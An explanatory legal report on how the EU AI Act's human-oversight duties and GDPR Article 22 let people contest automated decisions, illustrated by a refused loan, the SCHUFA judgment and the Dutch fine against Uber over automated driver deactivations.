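# Human oversight and the right to contest AI decisions under the EU AI Act and the GDPR

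## What do the two laws regulate, and whom do they give power to?

In the European Union, two laws govern how people can correct decisions that organisations make about them with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers the use of information about people and gives them rights against the organisations that use it. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers AI systems themselves, much as other EU laws cover lifts or medical devices. It works mainly by putting duties on the companies that make the systems and the organisations that run them. Many decisions fall under both laws, which give the power to correct a mistake to different parties.

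A refused loan involves most of the relevant parties. A software company builds a system that turns loan applications into credit scores. A bank buys the system and sets the score below which it refuses a loan. A bank employee monitors the system and can overrule it. The applicant is refused and thinks her score is wrong. The software company can retrain the model, the bank can change the threshold or stop using the system, and the employee can reverse this refusal. The applicant can only make demands of others, and the two laws differ on what she may demand and who must respond.

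### A law about data and a law about products

The GDPR protects people's "fundamental rights and freedoms", in particular their right to the protection of personal data (Article 1, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*). It regulates "processing", which is almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, such as collecting it, storing it or running it through a model. That person is the "data subject". Whoever decides why and how to process the data is the "controller", and a company that processes data on a controller's instructions is a "processor". Data subjects assert most of their rights against the controller. One of these rights is in Article 22 (reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR*), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects and lets people contest many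 of the decisions it still allows.

The AI Act is based on the EU's approach to product safety. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 9* (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) ties the Act to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general scheme for products. Under that scheme, a manufacturer checks its product against legal requirements before selling it, and national market surveillance authorities inspect products on sale and can order unsafe ones off the market. Fazlioglu, in *EU AI Act*, a chart for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the Act as product safety regulation that incorporates a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR establishes such rights directly.

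Product safety law has little need for individual challenges, because a lift with faulty brakes is unsafe for every passenger and the remedy is to repair or recall it. A credit model can meet every technical requirement and still be wrong about one applicant, for example because the bank's data still includes a debt she has just paid off. Recalling the model would not correct that error. If she gets her refusal reversed, the model stays the same for the next applicant. That seems a decent reason to have both kinds of law, provided that they work together.

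Formally, neither law displaces the other, so a bank has to obey both. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, and under Recital 10 people keep all their data protection rights, including those on solely automated decisions (decisions with no meaningful human involvement). Recital 9 adds that the Act should make existing rights and remedies more effective, through measures such as technical documentation and record-keeping. These clauses leave open what happens when a bank, in obeying one law, changes the facts on which the other depends.

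### Who holds which role

The AI Act defines roles by what someone does with an AI system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the definitions with this year's changes. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. In the loan case, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that builds its own scoring model is both.

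The provider and the deployer are the system's principals, meaning the parties entitled to direct and correct it, though neither law uses the word in this sense. The Act requires a deployer to assign human oversight to a competent person, who monitors the system and if necessary overrides or stops it. The bank's employee who does this job, the overseer, acts for the bank and is not a principal.

The applicant is an affected person, someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of an AI system. Article 2 extends the Act to "affected persons that are located in the Union", but the Act's list of definitions does not include the term. Affected persons are also not "operators", the Act's collective term for providers, deployers, importers and the other businesses in the supply chain.

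| In the loan case | Role under the AI Act | Role under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Provider | Controller, processor or neither, depending on what it does with personal data |
| Bank | Deployer | Controller |
| Bank employee | Overseer | None of their own; acts for the controller |
| Applicant | Affected person | Data subject |

The software company's role under the GDPR depends on its business. If it sells the bank a finished program and never sees an application, it has no GDPR role in the loan decision. The applicant then has no data protection right against the company, even though it is the party best placed to repair a faulty model. If it runs the model on its own servers for the bank, it is a processor. If it trained the model on people's repayment histories for its own purposes, it was a controller for that training, but its obligations are to the people in the training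 data, who may never have applied to this bank. A credit agency that calculates scores from its own files is also a controller. Since a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, such an agency may itself be taking the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on its score (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

Whether Article 22 applies depends on how the bank reached its decision, while the AI Act's main duties depend on what the system is for. If an employee seriously weighs the score and refuses the loan, the decision falls outside Article 22, but the AI Act still covers the scoring system. Conversely, a bank that automatically closes an account because a fraud detector flagged it may well have made a decision covered by Article 22, even though the AI Act's entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

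### What counts as high-risk

The AI Act's human oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, if the EU laws listed in Annex I already require an outside body to check that product. Examples include certain lifts, toys and medical devices. The second, which is the relevant one for most decisions about people, covers the uses listed in Annex III.

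Annex III has eight headings:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)* reproduces the Annex III entries, which are fairly specific. They include systems for filtering job applications, deciding whether someone qualifies for public benefits, and evaluating creditworthiness. Recital 58 says credit scoring is included because a score determines access to money and to services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and because scoring systems may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination or create new ones.

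A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a later assessment. The provider makes this judgement before the system goes on sale. It must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can request the documents. However, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which in data protection law means automatically evaluating personal matters such as someone's finances. The provider of a credit-scoring system therefore cannot exempt it. For systems that do not profile people, the provider makes the initial decision on whether the Act's protections apply, and the people affected have no part in it.

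According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that having a human take the final decision does not by itself remove a system from Annex III. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow them.

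### Where the rules came from

The rule on automated decisions is much older than the AI Act. Rijo traces it to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978, which restricted the use of automated processing in court decisions that assess human behaviour. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Automating Society 2019*, describes that law as an unconditional ban on automated decision-making. That description fits the rule for courts better than the rule for public bodies and companies, which Article 2 allowed to use an automated profile of a person as long as it was not the sole basis for the decision. The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR seems to come from Article 2 of the French law.

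Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea beyond France. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) called it a "qualified right", and it remains qualified. The GDPR replaced the directive, kept the rule as Article 22 and added an explicit mention of profiling. The rule has always been part of personal data law and has always applied to individual decisions.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its draft closely followed the product safety model. It put duties on providers and on "users", the draft's word for deployers. It gave affected persons no individual remedies, so a refused applicant could not lodge a complaint or ask for an explanation under it. The European Parliament added both rights in the negotiating position it adopted on 14 June 2023. According to European Sources Online's chronology, the negotiators reached an informal agreement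 that December, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

Both additions survived in the Act, which has more than a hundred articles. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* summarises Article 85 as allowing anyone with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86 gives some affected persons a right to an explanation from the deployer. Neither article entitles the applicant to a new decision, so she still needs the GDPR or another law outside the AI Act for that.

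### What applies now

Much of the AI Act's side of the arrangement has yet to start. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date an amending law came into force, the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its recitals give the reasons for delay: the technical standards that would help providers comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. The new dates are:

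- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include credit scoring, hiring and welfare
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I

The postponement covers the classification rules, the requirements for the systems, including human oversight, and the duties of providers and deployers. Other parts went ahead, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) lists among them transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes and the start of enforcement for prohibitions that already applied.

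The right to an explanation in Article 86 sits in Chapter IX of the Act, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, and the Omnibus did not postpone that chapter. On its face, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably reaches few people so far. It covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and the section that defines high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before that date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers most credit scoring systems now in use.

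Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A bank could buy a scoring system in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027 and have none of the high-risk duties for it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, but there is no such final date for private banks and employers.

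Someone refused a bank loan in December 2026 therefore depends almost entirely on the GDPR. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, have been preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. The first draft had not yet appeared in June 2026, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) said the final version might come at the end of the year.

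### Two tests for the division

Whether it makes sense to divide correction in this way depends on both the rules and what people can do with them.

The division is coherent if obeying one rule does not defeat another, and if every kind of error has someone able to correct it. The first condition fails if the bank gives its overseer a real say in each refusal and the applicant loses her right to contest because the decision is no longer solely automated. The second fails if the model gives everyone from one district a slightly lower score, but the applicant can challenge only her own score and the software company has no way of learning about the pattern.

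The division between the two laws is workable if people can learn of their rights, use them, get an answer and enforce it. A loan applicant who never finds out that a model scored her has no reason to ask for a human to review her case. An applicant who asks and gets a form letter needs an authority or court that will deal with her complaint while the loan still matters to her.

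## What can a person demand under Article 22 of the GDPR?

Paragraph 1 of Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions with serious effects. Paragraph 2 lists the exceptions, and paragraph 3 gives people the right to contest some of the decisions that those exceptions permit. Paragraph 4 adds stricter rules for sensitive data. Someone whose loan application a bank has rejected automatically therefore has to find out whether Article 22 covers the rejection, and which exception the bank relies on, before she can tell what she may demand.

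### Which decisions fall under it

The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ, the anonymous claimant, a loan after receiving negative information about her from the agency. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions hold together:

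- there is a "decision"
- it is "based solely on automated processing"
- it has legal effects on the person, or affects them "similarly significantly"

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly. Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", and the Court concluded that calculating a credit score can qualify. A decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee merely passes on the computer's result.

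The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) give the fullest guidance on which effects bring a decision under Article 22. The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them on the day the GDPR began to apply. An automated decision has a legal effect if, for example, it cancels a contract, denies someone child or housing benefit, or refuses them entry to a country. Decisions on credit, jobs, health services and university places could have similarly significant effects.

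The Working Party admitted that it could not draw the line precisely. It thought most targeted advertising falls below the line, but repeatedly showing adverts for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty might not. It also gave the example of a credit card company that cuts a customer's limit based on an analysis of other customers in her area who shop at the same stores, rather than on her own repayment history.

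### When an organisation may decide automatically

Article 22(2) makes three exceptions: when the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception requires an automated decision to be necessary, which is a stricter test than convenience. On the Working Party's reading, a bank cannot use the exception if it could achieve the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. The guidelines give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without software. That seems fairly generous to large organisations, since most of them can cite large numbers of applications. A lender with a dozen applications a week would find it much harder to explain why no employee could read them.

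Recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something a law could authorise. But the CJEU held that national parliaments may not authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy and data minimisation, or that has no lawful basis under Article 6.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, paragraph 3 requires the controller to provide "at least" human intervention, a chance for the person to express a view, and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, the safeguards have to be in that law. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) pointed out that the GDPR does not specify which safeguards are suitable in that case, and that member states had taken different approaches.

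A year later the CJEU filled much of this gap by holding that an authorising law must include at least the same three rights. The law must also require the controller to use appropriate statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discrimination.

The minimum is therefore the same under all three exceptions, but people may have to look for it in different places. If a welfare office refuses housing benefit through an automated system that national law authorises, the claimant should find her right to a review in that law. If it is missing, she cannot simply rely on paragraph 3. She has to argue that the law is not a valid authorisation, so the refusal was unlawful. Article 23 could weaken her position further, because it lets legislatures restrict the rights in Articles 12 to 22 for purposes including taxation and social security, as long as the restriction is necessary and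 proportionate and respects the essence of fundamental rights.

| Basis for the automated decision | Example | Source of the right to contest |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | An online lender refuses a loan within seconds | Article 22(3) |
| EU or national law | A tax office's software flags a return as fraudulent and imposes a penalty | The authorising law, which must contain at least the same three rights |
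| Explicit consent | A customer agrees to an instant automated decision | Article 22(3) |
| None of these | A company automates decisions without needing to, and without consent | None in Article 22(3), because the decision is unlawful |

Paragraph 4 restricts all three exceptions where the decision uses "special categories" of data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation. The controller must have suitable safeguards and either the person's explicit consent to the use of those data or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Even if a contract makes automated lending decisions necessary, a bank cannot use applicants' medical histories in the model unless it also meets these conditions.

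The rules on children are less clear. Under Recital 71, solely automated decisions with significant effects should not concern a child, but Article 22 contains no such rule. The Working Party did not regard the recital as an absolute ban. It advised controllers generally not to rely on Article 22's exceptions to make such decisions about children, but accepted that they might sometimes need to, for example to protect a child's welfare.

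### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions. Lawyers have disagreed about whether this forbids the decisions or only lets a person object to them.

Suppose a bank automatically refuses 10,000 applicants and none of the exceptions applies. If Article 22(1) is a right to object, the bank has done nothing wrong until somebody objects. It then owes a human decision only to those who do, so applicants who never learn that a computer refused them get nothing. If Article 22(1) is a prohibition, all 10,000 refusals were unlawful when the bank made them, and a data protection authority can act even if no applicant has invoked the article.

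The Working Party argued for a prohibition, on several grounds:

- The chapter on people's rights also contains duties that controllers must fulfil unasked, such as the duty to inform people about the use of their data. The word "right" therefore does not show that the person has to act first.
- Article 21, which does contain a right to object, obliges controllers to bring that right explicitly to people's attention. Article 22 has no equivalent duty.
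- The consent exception would make little sense beside a right to object, since nobody can both consent and object to the same processing.
- An objection would always bring in a human. The contract and consent exceptions, which permit automation as long as a human is available on request, would then have no function.

The point about consent is weaker than it looks, because a defender of the other reading could reply that the exception only stops people from objecting to something they have agreed to. The comparison with Article 21 seems stronger. A right to object is of little use to people who do not know they have it, and Article 21 shows that the drafters knew how to make controllers tell them.

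Lazcoz and de Hert report that most legal scholars and district courts in The Hague and Amsterdam also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition, while Luca Tosoni argued that it gives people a right to object. The CJEU settled the matter for now in SCHUFA. It described Article 22(1) as "a prohibition in principle" and held that it can be infringed even if the person affected does not invoke it. According to Rijo, the European Commission later tried to change this reading.

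On the prohibition reading, the rights in paragraph 3 apply only to decisions that the contract or consent exception permits. If the bank had no exception to rely on, the applicant can complain that it should never have made the decision this way, but, oddly, paragraph 3 gives her no right to have it reviewed. Lazcoz and de Hert describe the prohibition as requiring a human "in the loop" before the decision, and the exceptions as providing a human on request afterwards.

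In practice she would probably ask for a review anyway. The bank would owe her one if it relied on the contract exception, and it would be admitting an infringement if it said that no exception applied. Its remaining option would be to say that a human took part in the decision, which would place the refusal outside Article 22.

### Intervention, a view and a challenge

Article 22(3) entitles a person to obtain human intervention from the controller, express their point of view, and contest the decision. These entitlements serve different purposes, though it is easy to treat them as a single right to "speak to a human".

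The Working Party says human intervention should come from a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the decision, and who thoroughly assesses all the relevant data, including anything new the affected person supplies. A call-centre worker who can only read out the score does not meet that standard. *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, from the EU-funded research project PANELFIT, adds that the reviewer should be qualified to discover biases the machine may have created, citing the European Data Protection Board's guidance on data protection by design. Such biases are hard to detect for a reviewer who sees one file at a time.

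The right to express a point of view lets the applicant add information to the review. She can tell the bank that she has paid off the debt on her record, or that she missed two payments because she was in hospital. The model may have no field for the hospital stay, so this may be the bank's first chance to take it into account. The bank has to let her make the point and, under the Working Party's standard, has to consider it, but it does not have to agree.

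The right to contest concerns the result of the decision. The GDPR does not define "contest", but it must mean more than expressing a view, because the drafters listed the two separately. The most natural reading is that the controller has to reconsider whether the decision was right and change it if it was wrong. The Working Party's loan example supports this reading, since the lender provides contact details so that the applicant can ask it to reconsider a refusal. Contesting the refusal does not entitle the applicant to the loan, and nothing in Article 22 shifts the burden of proof to the lender.

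A challenge can rest on quite different grounds. The applicant may say that:

- the bank used wrong facts
- the facts were right, but the conclusion does not fit her
- the bank broke the law, for example by using health data without her explicit consent

A loan applicant can use the right to rectification in Article 16 to correct wrong facts, both in the data used to produce her credit score and in the score itself. This right does not help much when she disputes the conclusion drawn from the facts. The Working Party gives the example of a doctor's surgery whose computer places a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. Even if he never develops it, the profile was not necessarily inaccurate, because it expressed only a statistical likelihood. He may add a supplementary statement to the record, but he cannot insist that the surgery correct it. A credit score also expresses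 a likelihood, so an applicant who would have repaid the loan cannot prove the score false. Her better course is to contest the bank's decision based on it.

Any of these grounds is hard to argue without knowing how the bank reached its decision. Controllers must tell people in advance when they use solely automated decision-making and give them meaningful information about its logic. Article 15 also lets people ask for that information later.

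The review takes place inside the organisation that made the decision, because Article 22(3) provides for intervention "on the part of the controller". A bank employee, or somebody the bank has engaged, reviews the loan applicant's case. The software company that built the model owes her no review unless it is also a controller. Where a credit agency's score itself counts as the decision, as in SCHUFA, the agency is the controller and must provide the intervention. Its reviewer can correct the score but cannot grant the loan, so the applicant must then return to the bank.

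Regulators have enforced these safeguards separately from the prohibition. In June 2021 the Italian authority fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million for several violations, as Lazcoz and de Hert recount. One was the company's failure to put the paragraph 3 measures in place for the automated decisions it made about its riders under the contract exception.

### What the text leaves open

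Article 22 sets no time limit, but Article 12 partly supplies one (European Union, 2016). A controller must tell the person what action it has taken on a request under Articles 15 to 22 within one month, and may extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. Presumably the controller must therefore finish the review by then, though a bank could argue that starting one counts as action. Three months is a long time for someone who needs the loan to complete a house purchase. The Working Party suggested putting a link to an appeals process next to the automated decision, with agreed timescales for the review, but only as good practice.

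Article 12 also makes the review free of charge. The controller may charge a fee or refuse a request only if it can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. An applicant who keeps asking for a new review of the same refusal could be charged or turned down on this ground.

A controller that takes no action on a request must explain why and tell the person that she can complain to an authority or go to court. But a controller that reviews the decision and upholds it has no equally explicit duty in Article 12 or Article 22 to give its reasons. Recital 71 includes a right to an explanation "of the decision reached after such assessment", but recitals are not binding on their own. A bank could send a one-line letter confirming the refusal and argue that it had complied. The applicant would then have to use Article 15 to get a fuller explanation.

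Article 22 also does not require the reviewer to be independent. A bank's reviewer must be able to change the decision, but may work in the department that set the score threshold, report to the manager who chose the software, or have a target for rejecting risky loans. Courts and ombudsmen separate the reviewer from the original decision-maker because people are reluctant to overturn their own decisions or those of their colleagues.

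Contesting a decision does not suspend it. Article 18 partly makes up for this, because a controller may generally only store disputed data while it checks their accuracy. That could stop a bank from using a disputed debt in new decisions, but it does not obviously undo an old one. Suspending a loan refusal would not help much anyway, because the applicant would still have no loan. Suspension would matter far more to someone who has lost existing income, a benefit or an account because of the decision.

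### Complaints, courts and compensation

A person who cannot resolve the matter with the controller can complain to a data protection authority under Article 77, in particular where she lives, where she works or where the infringement took place. Under Article 78 she can take the authority to court if she disagrees with its binding decision, or if it fails to handle her complaint or does not update her within three months. Under Article 79 she can sue the controller without first complaining to the authority, usually in the courts of her own country. Article 82 entitles her to compensation for financial or other damage caused by an infringement, unless the controller proves that it was not in any way responsible. She can also have a non-profit organisation complain or sue on her behalf and, where national law allows, claim compensation for her.

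Whichever route the applicant takes, the authority or court decides whether the bank infringed the GDPR, not whether she deserved the loan. If the bank had a valid exception, used accurate data and gave her a proper review, there may be no infringement left to complain about, even if most lenders would have approved the loan. To get compensation, she has to show damage that resulted from the infringement, and a bank that ignored her request for a review can argue that the review would have ended in another refusal.

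OQ's case shows how long the official route can take. She complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018, asking it to order SCHUFA to give her information and erase data. The authority rejected the complaint in June 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred questions to the CJEU in October 2021. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, more than five years after the complaint, and the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

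Her case did help later complainants. SCHUFA had argued that a court should check only whether the authority had met its own obligations, such as the duty to process complaints. The Court rejected this argument and held that an authority's decision on a complaint is subject to full judicial review.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for events between 2018 and 2022, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings and, according to the authority, permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

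The Dutch authority found that Uber had violated the prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority, CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said of the deactivations, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Uber had stopped the violations by the time of the fine.

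The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the GDPR's "one-stop shop" procedure made the Dutch authority responsible for the investigation. The main steps were:

- 2020: the French authority receives the complaint, which the organisation supplements in 2021
- April 2021: the Dutch authority starts investigating, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*
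- December 2023: a €10 million fine for failing to inform drivers properly
- July 2024: a €290 million fine for transferring drivers' data outside the EU
- 17 August 2026: the decision on automated deactivations

The authority dealt with information and data transfers first, and the drivers waited about six years for a ruling on the decisions that had cost them their income.

Uber disputes both the findings and the amount of the fine. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports the company as saying that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it has never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, instead reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently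 by automated means alone, which would be an admission that it once did.

These defences concern different parts of Article 22. The length of a suspension helps determine whether its effects were significant enough for the article to apply, so a driver locked out for an hour has a weaker case than one locked out for a month. Human review before a permanent deactivation would mean that the decision was not solely automated. Paragraph 3 requires a chance to dispute a decision afterwards when an exception permits it to be automated, but that chance does not turn an automated decision into a human one. If no exception covered Uber's suspensions, a good appeals process would not have made them lawful.

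Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, and told Reuters that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and the fraud suspensions. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, which Rijo puts at about €44.5 billion worldwide in 2025. The fine is roughly 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%. It is the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's authority imposed on Meta in 2023.

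Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final decision. The drivers receive nothing from the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action for compensation. Lost fares are easier to quantify than the harm from a refused loan, but a claim under Article 82 requires an infringement of the GDPR, so Uber's appeal could weaken the drivers' case as well as the authority's.

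## What human oversight does the AI Act require, and whom does the overseer answer to?

The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system for as long as it is in use, whether or not anyone has complained. Human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, starts when an affected person asks for it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to that task and enable them to do it.

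### Designing for oversight and staffing it

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to build a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it during use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product. For example, credit-scoring software could show a bank employee which facts lowered a score and let her send the application for manual assessment. The provider can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second employee check a sample of refusals every week. Either kind may be enough, depending on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

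The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under paragraph 3, the bank remains free to organise its own staff and resources, so the Act does not fix how many overseers it needs, how long they should spend on a case or which manager they report to.

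Either the provider or the bank can breach the Act while the other complies. If the program displays only the word "refuse", the provider has probably breached Article 14, however good the bank's staff are. If the program is excellent but the bank assigns oversight to a trainee who has no authority to approve loans, the bank has breached Article 26.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, criticise how the Act distributes these tasks. The provider chooses most of the oversight measures, although the deployer knows far more about how it will use the system. A software company may not know that many of a bank's customers are seasonal workers whose income stops every winter. The Act does not oblige the provider and deployer to plan oversight together before the system goes into use. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its product after the sale, partly with information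 from deployers, so it may learn about the seasonal workers, but only after the model has scored some of them.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to exercise five listed abilities. The provider's duty is to make good oversight possible, so it is not in breach merely because an overseer missed an error they could have caught.

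Suppose a model gives a loan applicant 540 points and the bank's policy is to refuse anyone below 580. A bank employee has the score and the file in front of her.

**Understanding and monitoring the system.** The employee must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. If the software company trained the model mostly on salaried borrowers, its scores may be less reliable for the self-employed, and she should check a freelance translator's score of 540 more carefully. Monitoring also includes looking for patterns across applications. If refusals double in a week but the applicants are much the same, something has probably gone wrong with the model or its data.

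**Staying aware of automation bias.** The Act defines automation bias as the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output, and singles out systems that give people recommendations. The employee should know that a score of 540 on the screen will incline her to refuse. Later experiments in this field suggest that knowing about a bias is a fairly weak defence against it. As a stronger defence, Corrêa and colleagues propose that the deployer have overseers make their own assessment before they see the output. The bank can do this only if the software company's interface allows it, and many programs presumably show the score first.

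**Interpreting the output correctly.** The employee has to read the score as a likelihood. A 540 might mean that about one in ten such applicants fails to repay. She may also have a tool that lists the main reasons for the score, such as a short credit history. But Corrêa and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent and did not examine the explanation itself. An explanation can also raise an overseer's trust in a system that is malfunctioning.

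**Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output.** The employee can set the score aside and assess the file by hand, approve the loan despite the 540, or undo a refusal that has already gone out. Even if the software has a button for each of these actions, she needs the bank's permission to use it. If the bank's internal rules reserve every approval below 580 for the head of credit, she has the technical ability to approve the loan but lacks the authority that Article 26 requires.

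**Intervening or stopping the system.** The employee must be able to halt the system "in a safe state" using a "stop" button or something similar. The safe state is usually easy to identify for a factory machine, but it is less obvious for credit scoring, since refusing every applicant while the system is offline would not make anyone safer. A sensible design would send all applications to human staff instead. Article 26(5) separately requires the bank to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed.

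None of the five abilities requires the overseer to examine every decision. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an In Principle commentary from a Polish law firm, gives the example of a system that decides on salary increases. Its overseer might check only that the results stay within a defined level of parity, without analysing individual cases. A bank could likewise have someone monitor approval rates by age and district without anyone opening the applicant's file. This oversight could satisfy Article 14 and still leave the bank's refusal of her application solely automated, which matters for her rights under the GDPR.

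### Two people for biometric identification

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance without their active involvement, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed the match. If a stadium's camera matches a visitor to a photograph of a banned fan, two people must each compare the images before a guard turns the visitor away.

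Under Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, the two people who carry out the check may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It can be enough for the system to record their verifications automatically in its logs. Two colleagues in one control room could therefore satisfy the rule, although the second may be reluctant to contradict the first.

The two-person requirement also has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, showed its opinion of the exception in a presentation to a Council of Europe network on technology in the courts. *Human Oversight of the automated decision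 making process* quotes the exception and adds "[???!!!]" after "disproportionate". Other provisions of the Act still forbid police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on such a system's output.

Credit scoring has no equivalent rule. One overseer is enough, and she need not confirm a refusal before the bank sends it.

### Whom the overseer works for

Under Article 14(2), the aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. When a bank uses a credit-scoring system, the people at risk are mostly loan applicants, who have no say in the oversight meant to protect them. The bank chooses, trains, instructs and pays the overseer, who answers to it. The bank in turn answers to the market surveillance authority, with which it must cooperate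 under Article 26(12).

The Act puts no duty on the overseer personally, and Articles 14 and 26 do not require the overseer to hear an affected person. The applicant cannot use those articles to insist that the overseer read her letter, meet her or even give a name. If the applicant asks for human intervention under the GDPR, the bank may give her case to another employee who has never worked with the scoring system.

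It makes sense for the overseer to report to the bank, because the bank can change its threshold or stop using the system. An authority can also achieve more by fining a bank than by pursuing one employee. The bank and the applicant often want the same thing, since a bank loses money whenever it turns away someone who would have repaid.

The interests of the bank and its applicants diverge when a fault is profitable or expensive to fix. Suppose the overseer notices that the model gives everyone from one district a lower score. Stopping the model would protect those applicants, but the bank would have to process thousands of applications by hand. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of an EDPS report, includes the recommendation that overseers should be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions". Article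 26 requires that overseers have authority and support, which is less than independence. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report infringements of the Act, but this doesn't cover an overseer who only overrides more scores than her manager likes, because she has not reported anything.

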